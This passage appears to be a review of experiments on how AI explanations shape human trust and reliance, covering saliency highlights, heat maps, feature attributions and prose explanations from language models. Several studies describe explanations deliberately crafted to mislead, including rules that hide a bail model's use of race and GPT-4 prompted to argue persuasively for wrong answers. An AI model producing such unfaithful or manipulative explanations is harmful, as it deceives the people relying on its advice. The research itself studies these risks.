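The table shows one clear effect of explanations on stated trust. For the 76% classifier, random highlighting lowered the score from 2.6 to 2.2 and made participants feel they understood the system less well, while highlighting the decisive words left the trust score unchanged. For the 97% classifier, random highlighting did no worse than highlighting the decisive words. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that the three or four mistakes the 76% classifier made in each set of tweets made people wary, so they looked harder at the highlighted words.

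Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found a stronger effect. They showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs with labels from a simulated classifier, which was right either 95% or 70% of the time. Some students saw only the labels. Others also saw red boxes that supposedly marked the parts of the photograph the classifier had used. The boxes covered either sensible features, such as eyes, ears and snouts, or odd ones, such as background trees and patches of plain fur. The students then saw 50 new photographs, without labels or boxes, and predicted whether the classifier would label each one correctly.

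Students who had seen odd boxes expected significantly fewer correct answers than those who had seen sensible boxes or none. The type of box accounted for about 29% of the variation in how far students over- or underestimated the classifier. Sensible boxes did not raise expectations above those of students who had seen no boxes. When asked directly to estimate the classifier's accuracy, students who had seen odd boxes again gave lower estimates, but the difference was significant only compared with students who had seen no boxes.

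The researchers drew these boxes by hand for a classifier that did not exist, so the boxes looked wrong but there was no model for them to misrepresent. A real classifier might well rely on the grass behind a dog, and a box around the grass would then be an accurate explanation, just as "Posting" was for the classifier of religious posts. People usually can't tell whether an explanation is true of the model, only whether it makes sense to them. A company that chose explanations by users' trust ratings would therefore tend to reject accurate explanations of badly designed models.

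Nourani and colleagues describe the students' low estimates as underestimates, because the classifier had been right on 95% or 70% of the photographs the students had seen. The students' caution may still have been sensible, because they were making predictions about photographs the classifier had not yet labelled, and a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them could fail on a dog indoors.

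### Plausible explanations and wrong advice

The sensible boxes and the decisive words were plausible explanations, but neither raised trust above the level with no explanation. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues had people estimate jail time for 20 criminal cases with AI advice, and varied both the model's accuracy and whether its explanations were human-like. People trusted the more accurate model more, but human-like explanations had no general effect on trust. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues tested what they call bogus explanations, which are plausible but unfaithful, on people trying to tell winning Eurovision songs from losing ones. Fewer people followed the AI with bogus explanations than with none, and participants mostly went with their own intuition. Many people have opinions about pop songs, which may make them harder to persuade.

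Reliance seems to differ from stated trust. When the 97% accurate classifier made a mistake, people who saw the decisive words highlighted switched from a right answer to its wrong one 36% of the time, compared with 6% of the time for people who saw no highlighting. Yet the people who saw the highlighting had, if anything, lower trust scores. The gap in switching is large but uncertain, because the classifier erred so rarely that each participant had only about one chance to make this mistake, and each group had only about 32 people. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural results ambiguous and say that the measure needs further validation.

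*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl et al., 2026) found a similar split in a hiring task. The study's 218 participants rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's suitability score. Three scores were accurate, and the other three were 40 points too low, so an applicant who deserved 60% got 20%. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as English skills and final grade, had affected each score.

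The researchers skewed the charts for the wrong scores downwards as well. One chart showed an applicant's above-average final grade strongly lowering the score. The researchers hoped that participants would compare the chart with the CV and notice that something was wrong. Instead, participants who saw charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who did not (p = .003), while the charts made no detectable difference when the scores were accurate. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between seeing charts and distance from the wrong scores, and it comes from an exploratory analysis. Charts did not change stated trust, but they raised participants' ratings of how well they understood the algorithm from 2.58 to 3.04 out of 5.

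Trust depended more on whether a score surprised people. After each rating, Hunsicker and colleagues asked participants whether they had expected the algorithm's score. Wrong scores surprised people more than accurate ones, and in the researchers' statistical model this accounted for the whole drop in trust, from 2.97 to 2.53 out of 5, but less than half of the effect on behaviour. The researchers suspect that some of the rest is due to anchoring, in which people who see a low number tend to give a low number themselves. Participants' own ratings were on average 27 points away from the wrong scores, so they corrected for much of the error. The charts did not make the wrong scores any more surprising.

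The wrong scores always came with skewed charts, so this experiment can't separate the effect of a false explanation from the effect of having any explanation at all. An unskewed chart next to a wrong score might have exposed the error, or it might have reassured people just as much.

*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026), a study of more than 200 people, found that explanations written to persuade can preserve nearly all of users' trust even when the AI's answer is wrong.

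### How a 98% faithful explanation can mislead

The largest effect of an explanation's content on trust comes from an experiment in which every explanation had high fidelity. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) set out to build a model that experts would reject and then explain it so that the experts would accept it. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use in bail decisions. The students objected most to race and gender, and they most wanted to include previous jail terms and failures to appear in court.

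Lakkaraju and Bastani then used data on about 32,000 defendants to build a model that did the reverse. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted. One of its rules classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. Because the model was a short list of if-then rules, the researchers could show it directly to some students and find out what they thought of it. Other students saw one of three explanations, also written as rules. A program produced these by searching for simple rules that closely matched the model's outputs, and the researchers told it which facts to leave out and which to favour.

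Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and answered whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender shown | Jail terms and missed court dates shown | Match with the model's outputs | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
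| Explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had about ten students, so one person's answer moves a percentage by about ten points. The gap between 70% and 88% is the only hint that adding welcome features raises trust, and it means little with groups this small. The gap between 10% and 88% is too large to dismiss, and the students' written reasons mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. All the students had read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. No group judged the model without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations raise trust in general.

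Rules that never mention race can match a model that uses it, because facts about a person are correlated in real data. Lakkaraju and Bastani define fidelity as 1 − L(*E*, *B*), where L is the share of cases on which the explanation *E* and the model *B* give different outputs. L is averaged over the kind of cases that occur in the data. In the extreme case in their proof, a forbidden feature *x*₂ always equals a permitted feature *x*₁. The model outputs "yes" when *x*₂ is at least zero, but according to the explanation it does so when *x*₁ is at least zero. The explanation names the wrong feature, yet its fidelity is perfect because the data contain no case in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ, and only such a case could reveal the error.

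In practice the correlation is looser. A postcode, for example, predicts race imperfectly. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove a bound for this situation:

L(*E*₊, *B*) ≤ L(*E*, *B*) + 2ε_R + ε_A

Here *E*₊ is the cleaned-up explanation and *E* is the best explanation with no features forbidden. ε_R is how often the best possible model without the forbidden features would differ from *B*. ε_A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that substitute model must also satisfy the reader's wishes about features. If each of the three quantities on the right is 1%, the cleaned-up explanation differs from *B* in at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4% of cases. Its fidelity is then at least 96%, a figure the reader would have no reason to doubt.

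A high average match with the model can also hide errors about particular people. The explanation that persuaded 88% of students matched the model 98.2% of the time, which across 32,000 defendants leaves about 580 mismatches. In the worst case, if all of these fell in one group of 1,200 defendants, the explanation would be wrong for nearly half of that group. A judge also couldn't use it to check whether a defendant of another race would have got a different result, which may be what the judge cares about most. Rules that leave out race must give the same result for two defendants who differ only in race, even if the model treats them differently.

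Explanations can mislead users even when nobody intends them to. Lakkaraju and Bastani steered their program on purpose, but any method that looks for a short, accurate imitation of a model may pick a harmless feature over a correlated one that the model actually uses. They suggest letting users question the model, for instance by asking how it treats defendants of different races. When six other students could explore explanations this way, only one trusted the model.

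These results seem to conflict with Papenmeier and colleagues' conclusion, from their experiment with tweets, that high-fidelity explanations cannot trick users into trusting a bad classifier. But their bad classifier got nearly every tweet wrong, and participants could judge the tweets for themselves. The law students saw no predictions, so an explanation was their only evidence about the model, whose fault was in how it reached its decisions. Their position was closer to that of an official who has to approve a system before anyone uses it.

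### Wrong explanations of right answers

An explanation can also be wrong about the subject matter when the advice is right, and the reader may then learn something false. The risk is greatest for people who know little about the subject. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) cites a bird-identification study by Morrison and colleagues (2024) in which incorrect explanations deceived people with no prior knowledge of the subject and led them to rely on the AI inappropriately.

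Spitzer and colleagues tested what people remembered once they no longer had an AI's help. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task in which guessing would be right 33% of the time. Everyone read a description of the three styles and classified six photographs alone. They then classified twelve more, a quarter of them without help and the rest with advice from GPT-4o that was always right. The advice came alone, with a correct explanation, or with an explanation that did not fit the style GPT-4o had named. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without help and described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions.

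| Help during the main task | Accuracy in the main task | Accuracy afterwards, without help | Score for describing the styles | Trust in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% | 46.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% | 44.7% |
| Advice and correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 48.8% |
| Advice and wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% | 47.1% |

While the AI was available, people with wrong explanations did worse than people with correct ones (p = .021), but not significantly worse than people who got advice alone. The advice was always right, so every error was a case of underreliance, and people with wrong explanations overrode good advice most often. Some may have noticed the mismatch, since they could reopen the description of the styles at any time.

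Spitzer and colleagues conclude that people trust an AI more when it gives an explanation, whether or not the explanation is correct. The trust scores support this only weakly. People who had no AI gave a higher average rating than those who got AI advice without an explanation, so differences of two or three points may be noise.

They also conclude that wrong explanations damage people's ability to do the task afterwards, and call this a misinformation effect, after the finding in psychology that false information can distort memories. Their numbers support a weaker claim. In the final test, people who had seen wrong explanations scored about nine points below those who had seen correct ones, or roughly half a photograph out of six. This difference (p = .085) is significant only under a looser threshold than the usual .05. The people who had seen wrong explanations also scored about the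 same as those who had received advice alone, and twelve points above those who had received no help. So they still learned something from the AI, though perhaps less than they would have from correct explanations.

People who saw wrong explanations also did not forget noticeably more than the others. When the AI was removed for the last six photographs, accuracy fell by 22.7 points after wrong explanations, 22.5 after advice alone and 20.0 after correct explanations. It also fell by almost ten points among people who never had the AI, which suggests that those photographs were harder.

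The written descriptions of the styles give better evidence of lasting harm. People who had seen wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had received only the advice (p = .046). People given only the right answers had worked out the differences between the styles themselves, and the wrong explanations seem to have made this harder.

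## When do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

People who can't check an explanation against the model may still recognise a bad reason. If a program recommends refusing a loan and gives the applicant's postcode as the main reason, a loan officer might look at the application again. Much of the argument for showing explanations rests on the hope that people will follow advice that comes with good reasons and reject advice that comes with bad ones, which would reduce overreliance.

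Early experiments seemed encouraging because people who saw explained advice did better than people who worked alone. But in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) listed eight earlier studies, and in every one the AI would have done better with no human involved. In one of them, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will raise their accuracy, even if they are trusting it blindly.

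### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the AI were about equally good. In two of the tasks, people decided whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and unaided people in pilot studies were right on 87% of the beer reviews and 85% of the book reviews. The third task used logic questions like those in the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI scored 65% on these questions and unaided people scored 67%. The researchers recruited 1,626 people online, paid them for correct answers and told them after each case whether they had been right.

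Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score, such as 62.7%. Some participants also saw the words that most supported the recommendation, highlighted by LIME. This comparison was stricter than usual, because a low score is already a warning even without an explanation. No program could write usable explanations for the logic questions, so the researchers adapted them from a test preparation book. Where the AI had picked a wrong answer, they wrote a short argument for that answer.

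In the main study's beer review task, unaided participants were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were right 89% of the time, which was better than either unaided participants or the AI alone. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, accuracy was 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the other two tasks, the AI's help also made people more accurate, and adding explanations had no detectable further effect.

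Bansal and colleagues then split the cases by whether the AI was right. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that nearly everyone could judge correctly, so participants soon learned to be wary of it.

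The researchers also tried showing explanations for both answers, but only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. Participants agreed with the AI less often in these low-confidence cases, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Disagreeing helps only when the AI is wrong, and participants still had to work out when it was.

Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, reached a similar result using real datasets. Participants who saw any kind of AI prediction tended to make better decisions than those who saw none. They could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, but explanations did not significantly change this ability.

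### Showing people the whole model

These results might be due to the explanations being approximate, in which case people should catch more errors when they can see the model itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people.

Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. The two-feature model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot.

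These weights worked well for ordinary apartments. But neither model accounted for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both put far too high a price on an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction (p = .003), even though the weights gave them enough information to find the mistake, since the bathrooms alone added $1,050,000. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which the researchers cut all the prices to typical American levels.

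People who saw the two-feature model's weights were the best at guessing its predictions, but they were worse than people with a black box at correcting its error. This is a reason for caution about judging explanations by simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's output, because someone can predict an output accurately without noticing that it is absurd.

In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they learned there was a model, and this time seeing the model's weights made no difference to how well they corrected its errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had earlier distracted people from the apartment itself, and that estimating a price first had made them look at it properly.

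The researchers tested this idea in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message in red saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants who saw the message departed further from the model's price, by about the same amount whether or not they could see the weights. Without the message, those who saw the weights again did worse than those who did not. The researchers had also considered anchoring as a cause, because participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's price just before giving their own. The fourth experiment left out that step and the effect remained, so anchoring cannot be the whole explanation.

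These experiments used one kind of model, a few very odd apartments and people who were not property experts. But they show that low fidelity is not the only obstacle to rejecting wrong advice. People missed the error even though the weights described the model completely and accurately.

### Pooling the experiments

The result of a single experiment may depend on an unusual task, so researchers have combined the results of many. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare experiments that measured performance in different ways, it expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

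People helped by an AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference to either figure, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should spend less effort studying the effects of either.

Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues cite a study that used the same interface for several tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate. People detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and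 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are probably also better at judging when to override advice.

On average, explanations bring no reliable gain in performance. They may still affect what people do, since gains on right advice and losses on wrong advice can cancel out, as they did with the beer reviews. About 98% of the variation in how human-AI combinations compared with the better of the two alone came from differences between the experiments rather than sampling error, so explanations could help in some settings and harm in others even if their average effect is zero.

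Haag (2024), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, pooled studies of classification tasks and found that people did better with AI support that included explanations, but that the explanations were not the decisive reason. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled data on 4,589 participants to compare explained AI support with unaided decisions. That comparison alone can't show whether explanations help, because any improvement could come entirely from the advice.

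### Checking has a cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, looked for conditions in which explanations do help. They argue that overreliance, which other researchers had attributed to cognitive biases, is closer to a choice. People weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip the check and accept the advice.

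A little algebra makes the argument more precise, though the notation here is a simplification and not their own. Suppose a right answer is worth *b* to someone, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking costs effort *c* and always reveals a mistake. Accepting the advice unchecked is worth *pb* on average, and checking it is worth *b* − *c*. Checking therefore pays when

*c* < (1 − *p*)*b*

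If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its advice is worthwhile when the user values the effort at less than 10 cents. If a right answer earns one cent, the limit is a fifth of a cent. An explanation reduces overreliance when it lowers the effort of checking from above this limit to below it. It makes no difference if checking was already easy enough without it or still takes too much effort with it.

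Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas by asking 731 people to solve mazes. Each maze had four exits, only one of which could be reached. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn as a line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

In small mazes, which were easy enough to solve without the drawn route, seeing it made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. It made no clear difference in medium-sized mazes either. In the largest mazes, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall.

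The researchers then made the explanation harder to use by giving the same route in words ("left, up, right, up"), so people had to trace it themselves. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the drawn route, and about as many as people who had no explanation. In an exploratory test with 15 people, the researchers made the explanation easier to use by turning the line blue where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit.

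People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. In the last experiment, participants could give up part of their pay for an explanation. They would give up about 17 more credits out of 100 for a drawn route in a medium maze than in an easy one, and about 19 more for a drawn route than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations more when the explanations saved them more work.

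It is unclear how far this applies to the explanations that most AI systems provide. A drawn route proves that an exit is right if the user can follow it from the start to the exit without meeting a wall, however the AI arrived at the answer. (Here the researchers, not an AI, wrote both the answers and the routes.) Feature attributions rarely let users check an answer this way. Knowing that an applicant's salary added 0.12 to a credit score does not help a loan officer verify that the applicant will repay. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP gives users only a rough understanding of a model's output and does not necessarily show whether the output is true.

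They also use their account to interpret the results of Bansal and colleagues. Judging a review may have been too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and the arguments about logic questions may have been too hard to check. This would explain why explanations failed to reduce overreliance, but not why people followed wrong advice more often with an explanation on two of the three tasks.

### Explanations as a sign of competence

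Another account does explain it. People may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, just as a client may trust a financial adviser for always having reasons ready, without examining them. They would then follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, even if they did not read the explanation closely.

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues looked for this mechanism in an experiment with 200 people (*Unveiling the hidden layer*, 2026). Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half of them also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was 98% accurate on test data, so the researchers altered some of its inputs to make it wrong half the time. Participants never learned whether they had been right. On average, they switched from a right answer to the AI's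 wrong one 0.995 times and corrected a wrong answer 0.600 times, so the advice caused more errors than it corrected.

Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how these ratings related to the adoption of wrong advice.

| Path from perceived transparency to adopting wrong advice | Estimate |
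|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Among people who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent adopted less wrong advice. This direct path is the basis for the paper's statement that transparency directly reduces the adoption of wrong advice. But people who found the AI transparent usually also trusted it more and held it more responsible, and both were associated with adopting more wrong advice. Overall, higher perceived transparency was associated with adopting more wrong advice. It was also associated with adopting more right advice, to almost exactly the same degree (+0.174), so there is no sign that people who found the AI transparent were better at telling the two apart.

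This pattern fits the competence account, but the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but not transparency, trust or responsibility. Some participants might have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it several times. The explanations raised perceived transparency only modestly, and the correlation between seeing them and adopting wrong advice was 0.105, which could be due to chance in a sample of 200. Matschak and colleagues therefore show how explanations might increase overreliance, but they don't establish that this happened in their experiment.

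*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about how closely people read explanations. In the study, 283 people predicted whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out, both before and after seeing an AI's suggestion, which was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw which facts about the student had most influenced the suggestion, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

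In one explanation, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the people who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. In nearly 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's suggestion. Yet their accuracy rose from 65.5% before they saw the AI's suggestions to 72.3% afterwards, so they were not careless about the task. The hidden instruction came in an easy case where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer. People took about half as long over their final answer when the AI's suggestion matched their first, so they may have seen no reason to read on.

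When the AI disagreed with them, people switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. People with no experience with AI who read the text explanations could barely tell the difference. They switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. People with AI experience who read the same kind of text switched 51.1% and 36.9% of the time, respectively.

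Bar charts seem to have misled even experienced participants, who switched to wrong answers 59.0% of the time and to right answers 53.0% of the time. These percentages come from an exploratory analysis of small subgroups. The researchers also tested text and charts in a later round than highlighting, with a different AI, so differences between the formats may partly reflect those changes.

### Which account fits the results?

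The two accounts predict different responses to wrong advice. If explanations make advice easier to check, people should follow wrong advice less often, or at worst as often as they would without explanations. If people instead take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, they should follow wrong advice more often.

| Result | Cost-benefit account | Competence account |
|---|---|---|
| In the largest mazes, drawn routes reduced overreliance | Predicts this | Predicts an increase |
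| Written directions through mazes made no difference | Predicts this | Predicts an increase |
| Higher pay reduced overreliance | Predicts this | Makes no prediction |
| On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong | Predicts no change or an improvement | Predicts this |
| Text explanations persuaded people new to AI almost as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right | Does not predict this | Predicts this |

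Vasconcelos and colleagues see the result for written directions as evidence against the competence account. If people took an explanation as a sign of competence, those given directions they couldn't easily check should have accepted more wrong exits than those given none. But the researchers had deliberately removed most things that might encourage trust. They called the AI's answers "suggestions" and gave no information about its accuracy, and participants had already seen it make mistakes during training. People may rely more on an explanation as a sign of competence when they have little else to judge by.

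Neither account fits the apartment experiments well. If visible weights had made the model look more competent, people should also have followed it more closely on ordinary apartments, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference there in how closely people followed the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one. Distraction better explains why extra information made people worse at spotting an error, which the cost-benefit account gives no obvious reason to expect.

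The two accounts are compatible. People may check an explanation when it gives them something easy to check, and otherwise treat it as a reason for confidence. The same kind of explanation would then reduce overreliance in one job and increase it in another. One study of professionals found something close to this.

### Does expertise protect people?

Most of these experiments used members of the public, who might be easier to mislead than people who do a task for a living. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) studied two groups of professionals. Workers at a Siemens electronics factory each inspected 200 pictures of products for defects, and 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI's score from 0 to 100 for each image. In half the conditions, participants also saw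 a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most affected the score.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one. When problems are rare, this prevents someone from scoring well by calling every image normal.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heat map |
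|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers who saw heat maps followed more of the AI's right predictions and overruled more of its wrong ones than workers who didn't. They took no longer over each picture (about five seconds). Nearly three quarters of the workers with heat maps did better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This is among the strongest evidence that an approximate explanation can help people reject wrong advice, because the task copied the workers' real job and used a real model.

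The radiologists' overall accuracy also improved, but for a different reason. With heat maps, they accepted many more correct predictions but overruled slightly fewer wrong ones. The paper's title is accurate for both groups if performance means overall accuracy, but the heat maps did not help the radiologists reject wrong advice. They did not miss more disease as a result, since radiologists with and without heat maps both identified 90.4% of the X-rays that showed lesions.

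The difference may be due to how easily each group could check the AI's advice. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product next to the one they were inspecting. If a heat map marked one corner of a circuit board, they could compare that corner with the same corner in the picture and see at once whether a component was missing. Senoner and colleagues mention dust as one cause of wrong predictions, and a heat map centred on a speck of dust would reveal the mistake. Radiologists had no such picture. A heat map could show them which shadow had affected the score, but they still had to decide whether the shadow was a lesion, which was the difficult part of the task.

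Professional skill therefore did not guarantee that explanations would expose errors. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between types of participant across their 106 experiments, but they did find a large difference depending on whether people were better than the AI at the particular task.

Familiarity with AI seems to make people more sceptical of its advice without making them much better at telling right advice from wrong. In the study of university students' results, participants with experience of AI switched to wrong answers 32.3% of the time, compared with 40.2% for other participants. But they also accepted fewer right answers, 47.1% compared with 51.0%. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled even data scientists into trusting models too much when considering them for deployment, although that research measured stated trust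 rather than decisions.

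## What happens when a language model explains itself in prose?

The factory workers could use a heat map because it marked a spot they knew how to inspect. A language model explains its answers in sentences, which give people different things to check.

A bar chart showing that an applicant's salary added 0.12 to a credit score gives a loan officer little to check. A language model might instead write that the applicant earns £3,000 a month, that the repayments would be £300, and that the loan is therefore affordable. The officer can check both figures against the application and decide whether the conclusion follows. But the paragraph doesn't show how much the salary affected the model's output. The salary may have had no effect at all, because such explanations can misrepresent how the model reached its output.

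It is therefore easier to check whether a prose explanation makes a good argument about the applicant than whether it describes the model accurately. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. They were right 61.4% of the time without its explanations and 63.4% with them, but their confidence rose far more than their accuracy.

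Prose also states how the evidence leads to the conclusion, which people who see only scores have to guess. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* (2025) describes interviews with eight people who saw the words that best predicted whether a review was deceptive. All eight found the words confusing but still tried to work out why they mattered, and often guessed wrong. When a language model suggested broader patterns behind the words, all eight began to reason about those patterns instead. Eight interviews can't show whether their decisions improved.

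Fluent text can also connect a question to an answer with faulty reasoning. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to convince readers of wrong answers to commonsense questions. Online workers rated these explanations 4.85 out of 5 for fluency, so fluency didn't indicate that an answer was right. With the explanations, their average rating of how convincing the wrong answers were rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The rise was only 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ratings made without an explanation also differed by up to 0.78 between the three models' sets, so the size of the GPT-4 effect is uncertain.

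Developers also use language models to turn SHAP scores into prose. *Quality Without Usefulness*, which compared paragraphs about the right and the wrong case, also tested whether adding a paragraph to the scores improves estimates of a forecast's error. The estimates were correct 41.7% of the time with the scores alone and 39.2% of the time with a paragraph added. But two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, took the place of human readers throughout the study, so its results on confidence are only indirect evidence about people.

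### Neutral and persuasive explanations

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with 320 people on whether prose explanations improve decisions. Half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income, and the other half judged whether a student would pass a course. Each participant made 20 judgements using a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, and learned after each one whether they had been right. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction without an explanation. The rest also read an explanation written by GPT-4o in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to encourage people to read it.

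The researchers preregistered the hypotheses that more persuasive text would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. But accuracy did not differ detectably between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Compared with the prediction alone, only neutral explanations produced a statistically significant increase in reliance (p = 0.03). The increase with mildly persuasive explanations was borderline, and reliance tapered off with extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. The extremely persuasive texts used exaggerated and manipulative language, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to more skilful persuasion.

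GPT-4o was right in about 70% of cases, so following it five percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, would raise accuracy by only two points (0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5). An experiment could easily miss a gain that small, so the unchanged accuracy doesn't prove that people became worse at spotting errors. Comparing trials where the AI was right with trials where it was wrong gives more direct evidence. People who saw only the prediction followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some conditions more. This analysis was exploratory, and Marusich and colleagues give no significance test for it.

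The share of participants who did better than the AI's predictions was 30.0% among those who saw the prediction alone, 31.2% with neutral explanations, 22.5% with mildly persuasive ones and 23.8% with extremely persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. People took longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text, even though the timer started only when the whole text was on screen.

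The researchers generated the explanations in March 2025 with GPT-4o, which is now several generations old. They compared its texts with those of newer models and expect people to respond to both in much the same way, but they did not test this.

### Confident wording and missing steps

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, made smaller changes to the text. They showed 800 people one case each: a picture and description of a moral situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning written by GPT-4V. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and added an error to the rest by removing a necessary step, contradicting an earlier one or inventing a detail. They also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" or "definitely" and "obvious".

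Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

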